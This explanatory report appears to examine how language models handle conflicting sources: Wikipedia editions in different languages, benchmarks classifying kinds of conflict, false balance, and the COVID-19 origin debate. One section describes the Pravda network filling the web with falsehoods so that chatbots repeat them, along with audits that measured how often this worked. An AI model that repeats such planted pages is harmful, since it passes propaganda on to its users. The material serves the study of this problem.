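The prompts told models to answer from the documents, so a model that followed a wrong document was partly doing as instructed. The yes-or-no format also removes uncertainty that a good answer would keep. For example, the correct answer to "Can coffee help you lose weight?" is "yes", based on an analysis that concluded caffeine "might promote" weight loss. *ConflictScore* (2026) proposes a separate measure of how models handle conflicting evidence.

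### The language of the question

Wikipedia's language editions sometimes contradict each other, as the English and Arabic articles did on the status of Jerusalem. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Where's Waldo?* whether the language of a question determines which edition a model follows. They collected facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali Wikipedia but that were missing from the English article, and wrote about 12,000 questions on them in English and the other edition's language. For each of eight models, they kept only the questions that it could not answer unaided and that concerned events after its training cutoff.

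The model always received both articles, and only the language of the question changed. When the English article lacked the fact, the larger models found it in the other article regardless of the question's language. Three models with 8 billion parameters found it 12 to 18 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language.

The researchers then used a model to insert a conflicting version of the fact, such as a different date or name, into the English article. All eight models now tended to follow the article in the language of the question. On average, they gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 points more often when the question was in that article's language. The effect remained when the researchers altered the fact in the non-English article instead. In that test, GPT-5.5 gave the English article's answer to 76.5% of the English questions, but to only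 20.4% of the same questions in the other language.

Ki and colleagues found that the preference for local sources followed the language of the question, with no sign that it depended on whether the subject was local. Such a preference can be reasonable for local subjects, because editors in Seoul may know more about a Korean election than editors in London.

The inserted conflicts were about plain facts, while many real disputes between editions are about framing. The study also did not include Arabic or Hebrew. If the pattern holds for such disputes, two people who ask about Jerusalem in different languages could each get the account in their own language's edition, with no sign that the other exists. A real search could make this worse by returning mostly pages in the user's language.

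Ki and colleagues reduced the preference in two ways, both on the three smallest models. Switching off eight attention heads, components that control which parts of the input a model draws on, narrowed the difference by 4.8 points on average. Further training worked much better, cutting it from 63.0 points to 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the training required knowing which version was true, which is what people disagree about in a real dispute. It also rewarded the model for giving one answer in both languages. When nothing in the articles settles the matter, it would be better for the model to tell the user that the two editions disagree, as Ki and colleagues recommend.

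### Planted pages and missing pages

If models follow repeated and relevant-looking text, someone could try to influence them by filling the web with it. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin, was already doing this. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about false claims from the network, the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard used the term "grooming" for publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they enter training data or search results.

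*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, disputes this, arguing that chatbots cite such sites mainly because of *data voids*, subjects that few credible pages cover. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers in which a chatbot had identified the claim as disinformation.

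In their own audit, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four did both, using the Pravda link to support the claim.

Five of the questions came from NewsGuard. Another five were about narrow claims that only Pravda sites had reported, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. The other three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. Nearly all of the 34 citations, and possibly all, appeared in answers to the first two groups, and none appeared in answers about the well-known claims. The researchers argue that if the network had broadly corrupted the chatbots, its sites should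 have appeared in answers to ordinary questions too.

This is good evidence that people who ask ordinary questions seldom see these sites, but three well-known claims are a small sample. The two explanations are also compatible, since a chatbot can cite a planted page because a data void leaves it nothing better to cite. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk and doesn't seem to target neglected subjects, but a publisher that covers everything will cover many neglected subjects without targeting them.

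The differences between chatbots suggest that neither explanation is complete. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 citations, while ChatGPT and Gemini produced none, although all four chatbots faced the same shortage of credible pages, so how each company's system searches and filters must also matter. Gemini never cited Pravda but gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, so most of those answers had some other cause. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule out that the chatbots made some of them up.

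Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, and the audit's small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often the problem occurs. Of the 30 answers in the audit that cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim, about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". This false balance could leave a user thinking that the existence of the Armenian laboratories was an open question. When only a propaganda network's pages make a claim, the assistant should say so and add that it found no credible report of it.

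## Recognising what kind of disagreement it is

How a model should answer depends on why its sources conflict. For example, one web page gives the number of people who have visited the International Space Station as 244 and another gives 279, but the first number dates from September 2021 and the second from March 2024, so the model should give the newer one. Choosing the newest page would make no sense for "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", where a newer page is no more likely to be right.

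### Five classes of conflict

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted search results into five classes and defined a suitable answer for each:

| Class | Example | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | "When did the Titanic set sail?" One page gives 10 April 1912, another just April 1912. | Answer directly, without suggesting doubt |
| Complementary information | "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" It depends on the city. | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate |
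| Conflicting opinions or research | "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" Some pages report benefits and others advise against it. | Describe the debate and summarise each view neutrally |
| Outdated information | "How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage?" Pages give 35, 37 or 38. | Give the latest figure, perhaps mentioning the older ones |
| Misinformation | "When did season 5 of Prison Break come out?" One page gives the date of the last episode. | Ignore the wrong page and give the correct date |

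The people labelling the results separated complementary information from real conflict by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the pages. A search engine's short summaries often lack the detail needed to judge this. The summaries for "When did Toyota first come?" gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these were dates of different events in the company's history.

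### How well models follow the scheme

Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark of 458 questions from five existing collections, including 162 from Wan and colleagues' study of what makes an extract persuasive. Each question came with about nine Google results. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each question independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. They found no conflict in 161 questions, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or research in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in five.

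Models were not good at identifying the kind of disagreement. The best of five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 65.3% of the time, and the weakest 53.1%. A program that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

The researchers also measured how often a model's answer suited the class. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on:

| Class | Ordinary prompt | Told the correct class | Classify first, then answer | Classify and answer together |
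|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 90.1% | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 94.7% | 83.3% | 78.1% |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 87.9% | 73.3% | 69.8% |

With an ordinary prompt, the model did by far the worst on questions with conflicting opinions. Its unsuitable answers gave only one view, or several with a strong bias towards one. Asking it to identify the conflict roughly doubled its score, to about 70%, and telling it the kind of conflict raised the score to 87.9%. The model could evidently write a suitable answer, but often failed to recognise that the question needed one. The same prompts made it slightly worse on questions without conflict, where it may have started to see disagreements that were not there.

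Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own answers, and agreed with human graders on 89 of 100 examples. That is enough agreement to trust the large improvement on conflicting opinions, but not the small gap between the two prompting methods. The five misinformation cases are far too few to show how models handle false pages. Cattan and colleagues suggest that search engines keep most such pages out of the top ten results. But their questions came from collections chosen to produce conflicts, so the benchmark can't show how common any class is on the web.

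### One class for two kinds of question

The main weakness of the scheme for disputed reference works is that its third class is too broad. Cattan and colleagues put "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" in it together with "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", and prescribe a neutral summary for both.

Better trials can answer the question about paracetamol, but they can't show whether humans are good or evil, because two people who agree on every fact about human behaviour can still disagree about what counts as good. If one page reports a careful paracetamol trial with 2,000 patients and another reports a trial with 30 patients that found the opposite, a model that says only that studies disagree leaves out that the first result deserves much more trust.

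A settled question can also be put in this class. A search on whether evolution explains the diversity of life may return pages by biologists and pages by the Discovery Institute, and nobody could agree with all of them. The scheme's misinformation class fits some of these pages better, but a model can choose it only after deciding that one side is wrong, and the definitions don't explain how to decide that.

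The researchers' prompt shows how easily the decision can go wrong. It explains misinformation to the models using the question "What is the capital of Israel?", with one source that "correctly states Jerusalem" and another that incorrectly states Tel Aviv. Israel's parliament does sit in Jerusalem, so a page that just names Tel Aviv is a poor guide. But the English and Arabic Wikipedias differed on the city's status in 2017. A model that copied the example would treat an international dispute as one website's mistake. It would do better to say that Israel has its seat of government in Jerusalem and regards the city as its capital, but that most other countries don't recognise it as such.

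The philosopher of education Robert Dearden made finer distinctions in 1981. As Anders and Shudak (2016), in *Criteria for Controversy*, report, he separated four kinds of dispute:

- There is too little evidence to settle the matter.
- People weigh the same considerations differently.
- People disagree about which considerations are relevant at all.
- People start from different worldviews.

Dearden thought each kind was harder to resolve than the one before. Conflicting trials of paracetamol are usually of the first kind, and arguments about human nature are often of the fourth. The dispute over the "Gaza genocide" article was partly of the third kind, because Jimmy Wales and his opponents disagreed about whether governments' denials should affect the wording at all.

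### When a disagreement makes a question controversial

Teachers face a similar choice between teaching an answer as settled and presenting several answers for pupils to judge. Philosophers of education have argued for decades about which questions should be taught each way, and two of their tests are useful here.

A question is controversial by the *behavioural criterion* if a number of people disagree about it. Dearden rejected this test because it would make the shape of the Earth controversial as soon as enough people denied that it was round, however bad their reasons. He also feared that pupils would come to think that truth is whatever some group believes. Bezalel likewise argues in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy* that the test fails for conspiracy theories, which have plenty of believers.

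Under the *epistemic criterion*, a question is controversial only if people can reasonably hold opposing answers to it. Dearden proposed this test, and the philosopher Michael Hand defended it in 2008. Whether the Earth is round is not controversial by this test, even though people dispute it. The question of what best explains the dinosaurs' extinction could be controversial, if the evidence leaves room for informed people to disagree.

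An edit war meets only the behavioural criterion, however high the article's controversy score is. Hand also noted the reverse case, where some questions stay open but are too remote from people's concerns for anyone to fight about them.

Hand's main argument for the epistemic criterion is that education should make people rational. If a teacher refuses to endorse an answer that the evidence clearly supports, pupils may conclude that agreement matters and evidence doesn't. Warnick and Smith replied in 2014 that pupils may conclude, more sensibly, that the teacher wants them to work out the answer for themselves. This reply is convincing for a classroom but weaker for an assistant. Someone who asks an assistant a factual question and gets two opposing views will probably think that the experts are divided, rather than that the assistant is setting them an exercise.

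Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts the reply to Hand and defends the criterion in another way. He limits it to what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed is likely to make a big difference to someone's life. His example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. A doctor who knew this and never told a smoker would have done something wrong, and Tillson argues that a teacher who left it as an open question would have too. This argument applies to assistants with little change, because people ask them about drugs, diets and symptoms and act on the answers.

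### Who decides what is reasonable

Whoever applies the epistemic criterion may apply it badly. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a response to Hand, warns that teachers may mistake a controversial moral standard for an uncontroversial one and end up indoctrinating their pupils. A developer who makes this mistake could pass it on to millions of users.

Defenders of the criterion reply that the judge should not rely on personal opinion. Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and methods of checking claims that people have developed so far. Anders and Shudak make the test more concrete by calling a question controversial if it matters in pupils' lives and the relevant experts actually disagree about it. Tillson also relies on expert consensus, since nobody can check everything personally. He believes Everest is higher than K2 because he read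 it in a reliable encyclopedia, and he thinks this is a perfectly good reason.

Expert consensus can be wrong. Anders and Shudak mention Copernicus and the geologists who first argued for plate tectonics, and Tillson allows that Darwin may have had knowledge while his colleagues were still divided. But far more lone critics have turned out to be wrong than right, and a teacher or a model has no dependable way to tell in advance which are right. Either can still present a consensus as the current view of experts and update its answer when that view changes.

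Deciding who the experts are is harder. Anders and Shudak concede that people tend to trust experts who share their worldview, and that unbiased experts may not exist. They suggest distrusting experts who adopt an assumption only because it leads to the conclusion they want. This helps with a company's paid consultant, but not with the "Gaza genocide" article, where editors disagreed about whose views should count. When the choice of experts is in dispute, a model should name the groups and report what each has concluded, without picking one group as the judge.

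An assistant that presents every disputed question as open is still making a judgement about each one, and will often be wrong. Tillson observes that a lesson on the question "do vaccinations cause autism?" raises a doubt that the relevant experts no longer have. He would discuss such a claim only with pupils who believe it or might come to.

Warnick and Smith prefer a middle way they call soft-directive teaching. The teacher states a view and the reasons for it, then invites pupils to consider why it might be wrong. Tillson objects that a teacher who did this on every subject would leave pupils as confident about how the dinosaurs died as about whether they existed. This is a good objection, but it is about calibration. An assistant can state a view on both matters if it sounds nearly certain that dinosaurs existed and less certain about how they died.

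Hand returned to the subject in *Revisited* (2026), which surveys the past two decades of objections and still defends the criterion. That criterion is the better of the two tests for a model. It is weak at the boundary between settled and open questions, but the behavioural criterion classifies even the shape of the Earth as open.

### Noticing a contradiction at all

Neither test helps a model that overlooks the disagreement. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measure of how often models did this. The researchers started from the tags that Wikipedia's editors use to mark contradictions within an article or between two articles. Developers usually strip out these tags when they prepare Wikipedia for training, so a model learns both statements without the warning. The tags are unreliable, however, and the researchers confirmed only 130 of the 261 they checked.

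The confirmed tags were the basis for 253 questions, each with two passages that gave different answers. Some contradictions were explicit. For example, one passage said that three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and another said two. About a third took some reasoning to spot. For the sinking of the Lusitania, one passage gave the number of survivors, and the other gave only the number aboard (1,959) and the number who died (1,195).

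People graded the answers of five models to 48 of the questions. A correct answer had to report both versions and make clear that they conflicted, without preferring either. Llama 3 70B did this on 10.4% of the questions, and on 43.8% when prompted to pay attention to contradictions. GPT-4 rose from 6.3% to 10.4%, a difference of two questions. Nearly all of Llama's improvement came on questions where the contradiction was explicit.

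In a further test, the researchers asked the models directly whether two passages contradicted each other. GPT-4 found the contradiction and explained it sensibly about 88% of the time. When the researchers edited the passages to agree, GPT-4 correctly reported agreement in only 44% of cases and reported a nonexistent conflict in the rest. Telling a model to look for disagreement can therefore make it less accurate on sources that agree, which fits the small losses Cattan and colleagues found on questions without a conflict.

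These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the question of how to grade the answers still applies to newer models. Hou and colleagues wanted the answer to include both numbers of monks, while Cattan and colleagues would want only the correct one if the other were out of date or false. Both are right for the situation they tested. A model given only two passages of equal standing has no grounds for choosing between them, but an assistant that can search should look for a dated source before it tells the user that Wikipedia contradicts itself.

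### Several conflicts in one search

The five-class scheme gives each question one label, but a single search can return several kinds of conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces 500 questions to test how models handle this. A typical question is when Michael Jordan was born. One document is about the basketball player, born in 1963, and another is about a professor of the same name, born in 1956. A third gives a false date, 1998, and a fourth is irrelevant. A model passed only if it gave every valid answer and no false one.

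With all the documents in one prompt, the best of three models, Llama 3.3 70B, gave passing answers to 32.6% of the questions. The researchers then tried a debate, in which a separate copy of the model read each document and proposed an answer. Another copy summarised the proposals, and the readers could revise their answers over up to three rounds. This raised Llama's score only to 34.4%, but it raised Qwen 2.5 72B's from 20.6% to 26.4%.

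In a further experiment with Llama, one valid answer had more supporting documents than the other. The model more often left out the answer with less support, and its score without debate fell by up to 8%. In another experiment, adding more documents with a false answer cut the score by 46%. A rule that favours the majority of documents would leave out the professor, while a rule that accepts every answer would include the false date.

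Wang and colleagues made the false documents by swapping a name or date in a real one, which is much cruder than the slant in a disputed encyclopedia article. But real disputes mix their causes in the same way. A search about glyphosate can return an outdated page that cites the 2000 review without mentioning its retraction. It can also return the cancer agency's verdict on hazard and a regulator's verdict on risk, which are partly complementary, and studies of farm workers that really disagree. Because one search can return all of these, a model should classify each disagreement separately.

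### A short procedure

The two tests can be combined into four steps, which a model would apply to each disagreement it finds:

1. Check that the sources answer the same question. If they are about different things, places or dates, or use a word in different senses, explain the difference or give the current figure.
2. If they do, look for a record or an original source that shows one of them to be mistaken. If there is one, give the correct answer.
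3. If the conflict remains, ask whether informed people can reasonably hold each answer. Go by the relevant experts and their evidence, not by the number of pages or the length of an edit war. If only one answer is reasonable, state it, and mention the other only if the user is likely to have met it.
4. If more than one is reasonable, ask whether further evidence could settle the matter. If it could, report how strongly the present evidence supports each answer. If it couldn't, set out the main positions and the reasons for them.

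*How old is the Earth?* Most pages give an age of about 4.5 billion years, but some evangelical Christian pages give 6,000. Both figures answer the same question, and neither is a slip that checking a record would correct. The third step settles the matter, because geologists agree that the Earth is billions of years old. The assistant should give the scientific age without hedging. If the user asks about the 6,000 years, it can explain who believes this and why.

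Suppose a user asks whether paracetamol is more effective than placebo. The first step resolves much of the apparent disagreement, since a trial on headaches and a trial on back pain can reach different results without contradicting each other. The assistant should ask which kind of pain the user means or answer for each separately. If trials on the same kind of pain still disagree, informed people may reasonably differ, but more evidence could settle the matter. The assistant should therefore say which conclusion the better trials support, rather than neutrally list studies for and against.

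*Are humans fundamentally good or evil?* Some pages may report experiments on whether small children help strangers, while others discuss original sin or the philosophy of Hobbes and Rousseau. In the first step, the assistant separates out the experiments, whose results it can report as findings about behaviour. People who accept all these findings can still reasonably disagree about whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, and no further experiment would settle that. Of the three questions, this is the only one for which the neutral summary is right, provided it says who holds each view and what they mean by "good".

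## How much weight each view should get on a scientific question

Nobody has established where the virus that causes COVID-19 came from. The question is open by the epistemic criterion, since informed people can reasonably disagree about it, but more evidence could settle it. An assistant should therefore say how strongly the present evidence supports each answer. It should avoid both *false balance*, which presents two views as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one, and *false certainty*, which presents a view as settled when the evidence leaves real doubt.

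When the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) announced its experts' latest report on the origin of COVID-19, its director-general said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table", including a laboratory leak. The same press release reported the experts' finding that the weight of available evidence suggests *zoonotic spillover*, the passage of a virus from an animal to a person. An assistant that quoted only the director-general would make the two explanations sound equally likely, while quoting only the finding would hide how much remains unknown.

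### What false balance does to readers

The best-known study of false balance is about climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, took a random sample of 636 articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Over those years the United Nations' climate panel became increasingly confident that people were contributing to the warming. The researchers sorted the 340 articles that dealt with the cause:

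| How the article treated the human contribution | Share |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.7% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on the human contribution | 35.3% |
| Both sides, with the emphasis on doubt | 6.2% |
| The human contribution only | 5.9% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the second kind of article came closest to the scientists' own view. They also measured how newspapers covered calls for action, and Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they confused scientific findings with what governments ought to do. This is a good objection because a decision about mandatory emission cuts depends on costs and values as well as physics, so a balanced article may be appropriate. It doesn't affect the figures in the table, which concern only the cause. An assistant should also separate the science from the policy when a user's question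 mixes them.

A count of articles can't show what readers concluded from them. Koehler (2016) tested readers' conclusions in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* In one experiment, 402 Americans each read a claim about economics and saw what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain, which should have protected them from misjudging the consensus. Some also read one short comment from an economist on each side.

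The panel largely agreed on two of the four claims and was divided on the other two. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. But only 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

The comments made little difference to how readers saw the claims that divided the economists. On the claims with strong agreement, readers who saw the comments thought the economists agreed less and were less inclined to think the agreement was enough to guide government policy. One sentence from the 2% who disagreed weakened the effect of the 93% who agreed, even though readers could see the exact percentages.

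In three other experiments, people estimated films' overall review scores from the number of good, mixed and bad reviews. Those who also read the best and the worst review of each film distinguished less sharply between films that critics agreed were good and films that divided them. The effect was small. In the first experiment, the average estimate for the good films fell from 90.0 to 88.4 out of 100. The effect was larger when participants had to rate each review excerpt and so had to read it, which is closer to how people read a news story.

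Participants didn't know which films they were rating, and few probably had strong opinions about the economic claims. The effect may differ for a subject such as the climate, on which many people already have firm views. The experiments are still the best reason to doubt that a model can quote one expert from each side and then correct the misleading impression by stating what percentage of experts hold each view.

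The usual remedy is *weight-of-evidence reporting*, in which a journalist describes both views and tells the audience which one most experts hold. The BBC and the American broadcaster NPR both recommend a version of it. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes an experiment in which readers gave less weight to people who deny climate change after reading a statement of the expert consensus. Koehler's results suggest that such statements help but don't remove the distortion. A model should therefore start with the weight of evidence and give each view space roughly in proportion to it. It can state a small minority's main reason in a clause, even if the majority view gets a paragraph.

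### The complaint about Wikipedia's wording

Critics of Wikipedia's coverage of COVID-19 accuse it of false certainty. *A Brief Example of the Problem With Wikipedia and LLMs*, a blog post by Silent Lunch, reports that Wikipedia's article on the pandemic's origin said the virus most likely reached people through another animal and dismissed a laboratory leak as speculation "not supported by evidence". When the blogger asked three chatbots about the origin, Gemini cited Wikipedia and answered that the weight of evidence strongly favoured a natural origin. ChatGPT leaned the same way, while Grok, which used other sources for this question, gave a less certain answer. The blogger thinks a leak is at least as likely as spillover from an animal.

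These conversations, all from one person, can't show that Wikipedia caused Gemini's answer, because many scientific papers would have led it to the same conclusion. The blogger also argued with Gemini and ChatGPT until both moved towards the blogger's position, which is poor evidence that their first answers were wrong. A model should change its answer when a user brings evidence it had missed, but Silent Lunch itself warns that a persuasive user can easily change a chatbot's answer.

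The WHO's expert group offers a better test of the wording. Its 27 original members, known as SAGO, spent more than three years on the question. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) they set out the main evidence for an animal source:

- Many of the first known patients had a link to the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan or lived near it.
- Swabs from the market's stalls contained the virus, and the same stalls held genetic material from wild animals that can catch it.
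- Analyses of early genomes suggest that the virus entered the human population twice.
- Other recent human coronaviruses came from animals. The first SARS virus probably reached people through civets, and MERS came through camels.

This evidence has large gaps. Nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and the closest known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source. People may have caught the virus elsewhere and brought it to the market, where it spread.

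SAGO found no scientific support for the idea that someone had engineered the virus. It noted that nobody had presented evidence of an accidental leak beyond speculation. But it wrote that it could not rule a leak out, and that it could not assess the possibility because China had not provided the laboratories' safety documents or their staff's health records.

Wikipedia's "most likely" therefore matched the experts' conclusion, and "not supported by evidence" was close to their own words. But the wording, as the blogger quotes it, should have mentioned the missing records, because finding nothing is much weaker evidence against a leak when records are closed. Suppose an open inspection would find signs of a leak 90% of the time if one had happened, and never if none had. Finding nothing would then multiply the odds against a leak by 1 / 0.1 = 10. If the laboratories keep their records closed,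 so that outsiders would detect a leak only 10% of the time, finding nothing multiplies those odds by 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. The real search was more like the second case. A fairer sentence would be "No direct evidence of a leak has come to light, but China has not released the laboratory records that might contain it."

Some scientists go further than SAGO did. In the University of Sydney's *COVID conspiracies are threatening efforts to prepare for the next pandemic* (2025), virologists who published a much-disputed 2020 paper on the virus's origin accuse the media of false balance. They write, in a passage that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reprinted, that studies since the early days of the pandemic have reached similar conclusions, namely that the virus most likely came from an infected animal at the market and "was not the result of a lab leak". SAGO did not conclude that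 the first infection happened at the market, or that there was no leak. In *COVID's origins*, published in the journal Nature in February 2026, 23 of SAGO's original members again wrote only that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

### What the intelligence agencies' confidence means

American intelligence agencies disagree with one another about the origin. Combining the positions they published in 2023 with the CIA's change of mind in January 2025 gives:

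| More likely origin | Who holds this view |
|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | FBI (moderate confidence), Energy Department (low), CIA (low) |
| Infected animal | The National Intelligence Council and four agencies |
| Undecided | One agency |

Almost all of them agree that nobody genetically engineered the virus, and all agree that it was not a biological weapon.

The word "confidence" here describes the quality of the information behind a judgement, but a model can easily misread it as a probability. HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* quotes the CIA's statement that a research-related origin is "more likely than a natural origin" and that both remain plausible. CP24's *CIA believes COVID-19 likely originated from a lab* (2025) explains that low confidence suggests deficient, inconclusive or contradictory evidence. A model would therefore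 express false certainty if it wrote "The CIA has concluded that the virus leaked from a laboratory", and it would reverse the judgement if it wrote "the CIA thinks there is a low chance of a leak".

Scientific American's *Lab-Leak Intelligence Reports Aren't Scientific Conclusions* makes a fair distinction in its title. Outsiders can't check the intelligence agencies' evidence, and SAGO, the WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, asked for it without success. But the agencies may know things about the Wuhan laboratories that virologists don't. An assistant should report the agencies' views separately from the scientific evidence and say that the reasons for them are mostly secret.

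The choice of categories can affect how much weight each view gets. In June 2026 the US government released a 2020 assessment of COVID-19's origin by analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that the analysts put "equal weight" on natural emergence, the accidental release of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the accidental release of a modified one. If equal weight means equal probability, the probability of a laboratory accident is two-thirds. Someone who gave equal weight to "animal" and "laboratory" would put it at a half. Both figures come from how the possibilities were divided up rather than from evidence. Koehler suspects that readers do something similar when they see two opposing comments and drift towards fifty-fifty.

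Officials have also overstated what the agencies found. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies, wrote in *Press Releases 2026* (2026) that research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology is "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak that started the pandemic. The White House claims to give the "true origins" of COVID-19 in the full title of *Lab Leak* (2025). U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that has sued for records on the subject, found that the press release accompanying the June documents made stronger claims than the documents did. A model that ranks government sources first would probably repeat these claims.

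More records may come out. A CIA officer told the US Senate in 2026 that between 2021 and 2023 agency analysts had repeatedly judged a lab leak likely, and that managers had altered or suppressed their findings. A CIA spokesperson called the testimony "dishonest political theater". In November, Kamb (2026) reported a retired officer's argument that the government could release more records than it admits (*Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

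### Judging experts without being one

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He described five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give, including how well each answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can assess expertise think of them, as shown by qualifications for example
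- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

A language model has been trained on far more text than any layperson has read, but it can't analyze old swabs or interview laboratory staff, so it mostly has to rely on the same five tests a layperson would use.

One argument concerns the furin cleavage site, which helps the virus infect human cells. People who suspect a laboratory origin point out that researchers have inserted such sites into coronaviruses. SAGO replies that the sites also occur in other coronaviruses in nature, and that viruses can acquire them by exchanging genetic material. Even a reader who knows no genetics can see that this reply removes a reason to suspect a laboratory origin but isn't evidence against one.

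Most experts favour an animal origin for Covid-19. In a survey published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American research group, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts gave a natural origin a probability of 77% on average and a research accident 21%. About a fifth of them thought an accident more likely. On climate change, Koehler reports that about 97% of experts accept that people are causing the warming. The phrase "most experts" is accurate in both cases but doesn't show how much the level of agreement differs, so an assistant should give the figures where it has them.

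Qualifications help less than usual on the origin of COVID-19, because the question spans more than one field. Virologists are qualified to assess the virus's genome, but they have no special knowledge of what happened inside a laboratory in Wuhan.

The test for *interests* casts doubt on nearly everyone. Virologists want research on dangerous viruses to continue. China's government maintains that the COVID-19 virus arrived on frozen goods from abroad and that its own part of the investigation is over. American politicians have blamed each other's parties for years. An interest is a good reason to look for support from people who don't share it, though it doesn't prove that a view is wrong.

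A past record is useful because outsiders can check it. For example, anyone can see whether an astronomer predicted an eclipse correctly. But scientists have traced the origins of too few pandemics for past records to show which of the two camps is more reliable.

### Ten reports, or one report ten times

The number of experts who agree can be misleading. Goldman pointed out that a follower who believes whatever a teacher says adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. The follower's agreement counts only if the follower would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

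Suppose a reader starts with even odds on a claim, and each report is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then doubles the odds, and ten of them give

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

or a probability of about 99.9%. If all ten are copies of one report, the odds are 2 to 1, which is a probability of 67%.

Most real reports fall between these extremes, because their writers share some of their data, methods or assumptions. If *n* reports are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*, they are worth as much as

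n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reports. For ten reports:

| Correlation | Effective number of reports | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 1 |

The odds also assume that the errors follow a bell curve. Even a correlation of 0.2 removes most of the apparent certainty. At a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent reports never exceeds 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, no matter how many reports there are, so one independent report adds more evidence than a thousand more of the same kind.

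The formula assumes that all pairs of reports are equally correlated, and it can undercount independent reports when they aren't. Suppose nine newspapers print the same agency story and a tenth sends its own reporter. Of the 45 possible pairs, 36 consist of two copies of the same story, so the average correlation is 0.8 and the formula gives 1.2 independent reports. But there are clearly two, and they give odds of 4 to 1. It is better to group reports by where they came from and count the groups. By default, models tend to be influenced by the repetition.

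Such grouping reduces the apparent evidence on both sides of the debate over the origin of COVID-19. The studies of patients' addresses, genomes and market swabs use different methods, so together they should count for more than a single report. But they all depend on what investigators collected in Wuhan in the first weeks. For example, if investigators looked for patients mainly around the market, the addresses would cluster there wherever the virus came from. Reviews of these studies, including SAGO's, add expert judgement but no new data.

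On the other side, SAGO noted that three reports by members of the US Senate contain similar information. A House subcommittee's 2024 report cites the FBI's and the Energy Department's assessments, so a reader who counted the report alongside those assessments would count them twice. The CIA changed its position without any new intelligence. ProPublica reported that the FBI and the Energy Department reached the same conclusion for "different reasons", which would make their agreement more valuable. The public version of the intelligence report didn't give those reasons, so outsiders can't tell how independent they are.

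### Separate confidence for facts, experts and conclusions

An answer on an open question makes several kinds of claim, and the model should not be equally confident in all of them:

| Kind of claim | COVID-19 example | Suitable confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The first known cluster of cases was in Wuhan in December 2019. | Very high |
| Expert opinion | Most relevant scientists favour an animal source, and a substantial minority doubts it. | High |
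| Conclusion | An animal source is more likely than a laboratory accident. | Moderate |

A model that uses one tone for its whole answer will misstate how certain some of it is. Hedging everything casts doubt on facts that both camps accept. A confident tone throughout presents the explanation most experts favour as established fact, which is roughly how the virologists' article went further than SAGO.

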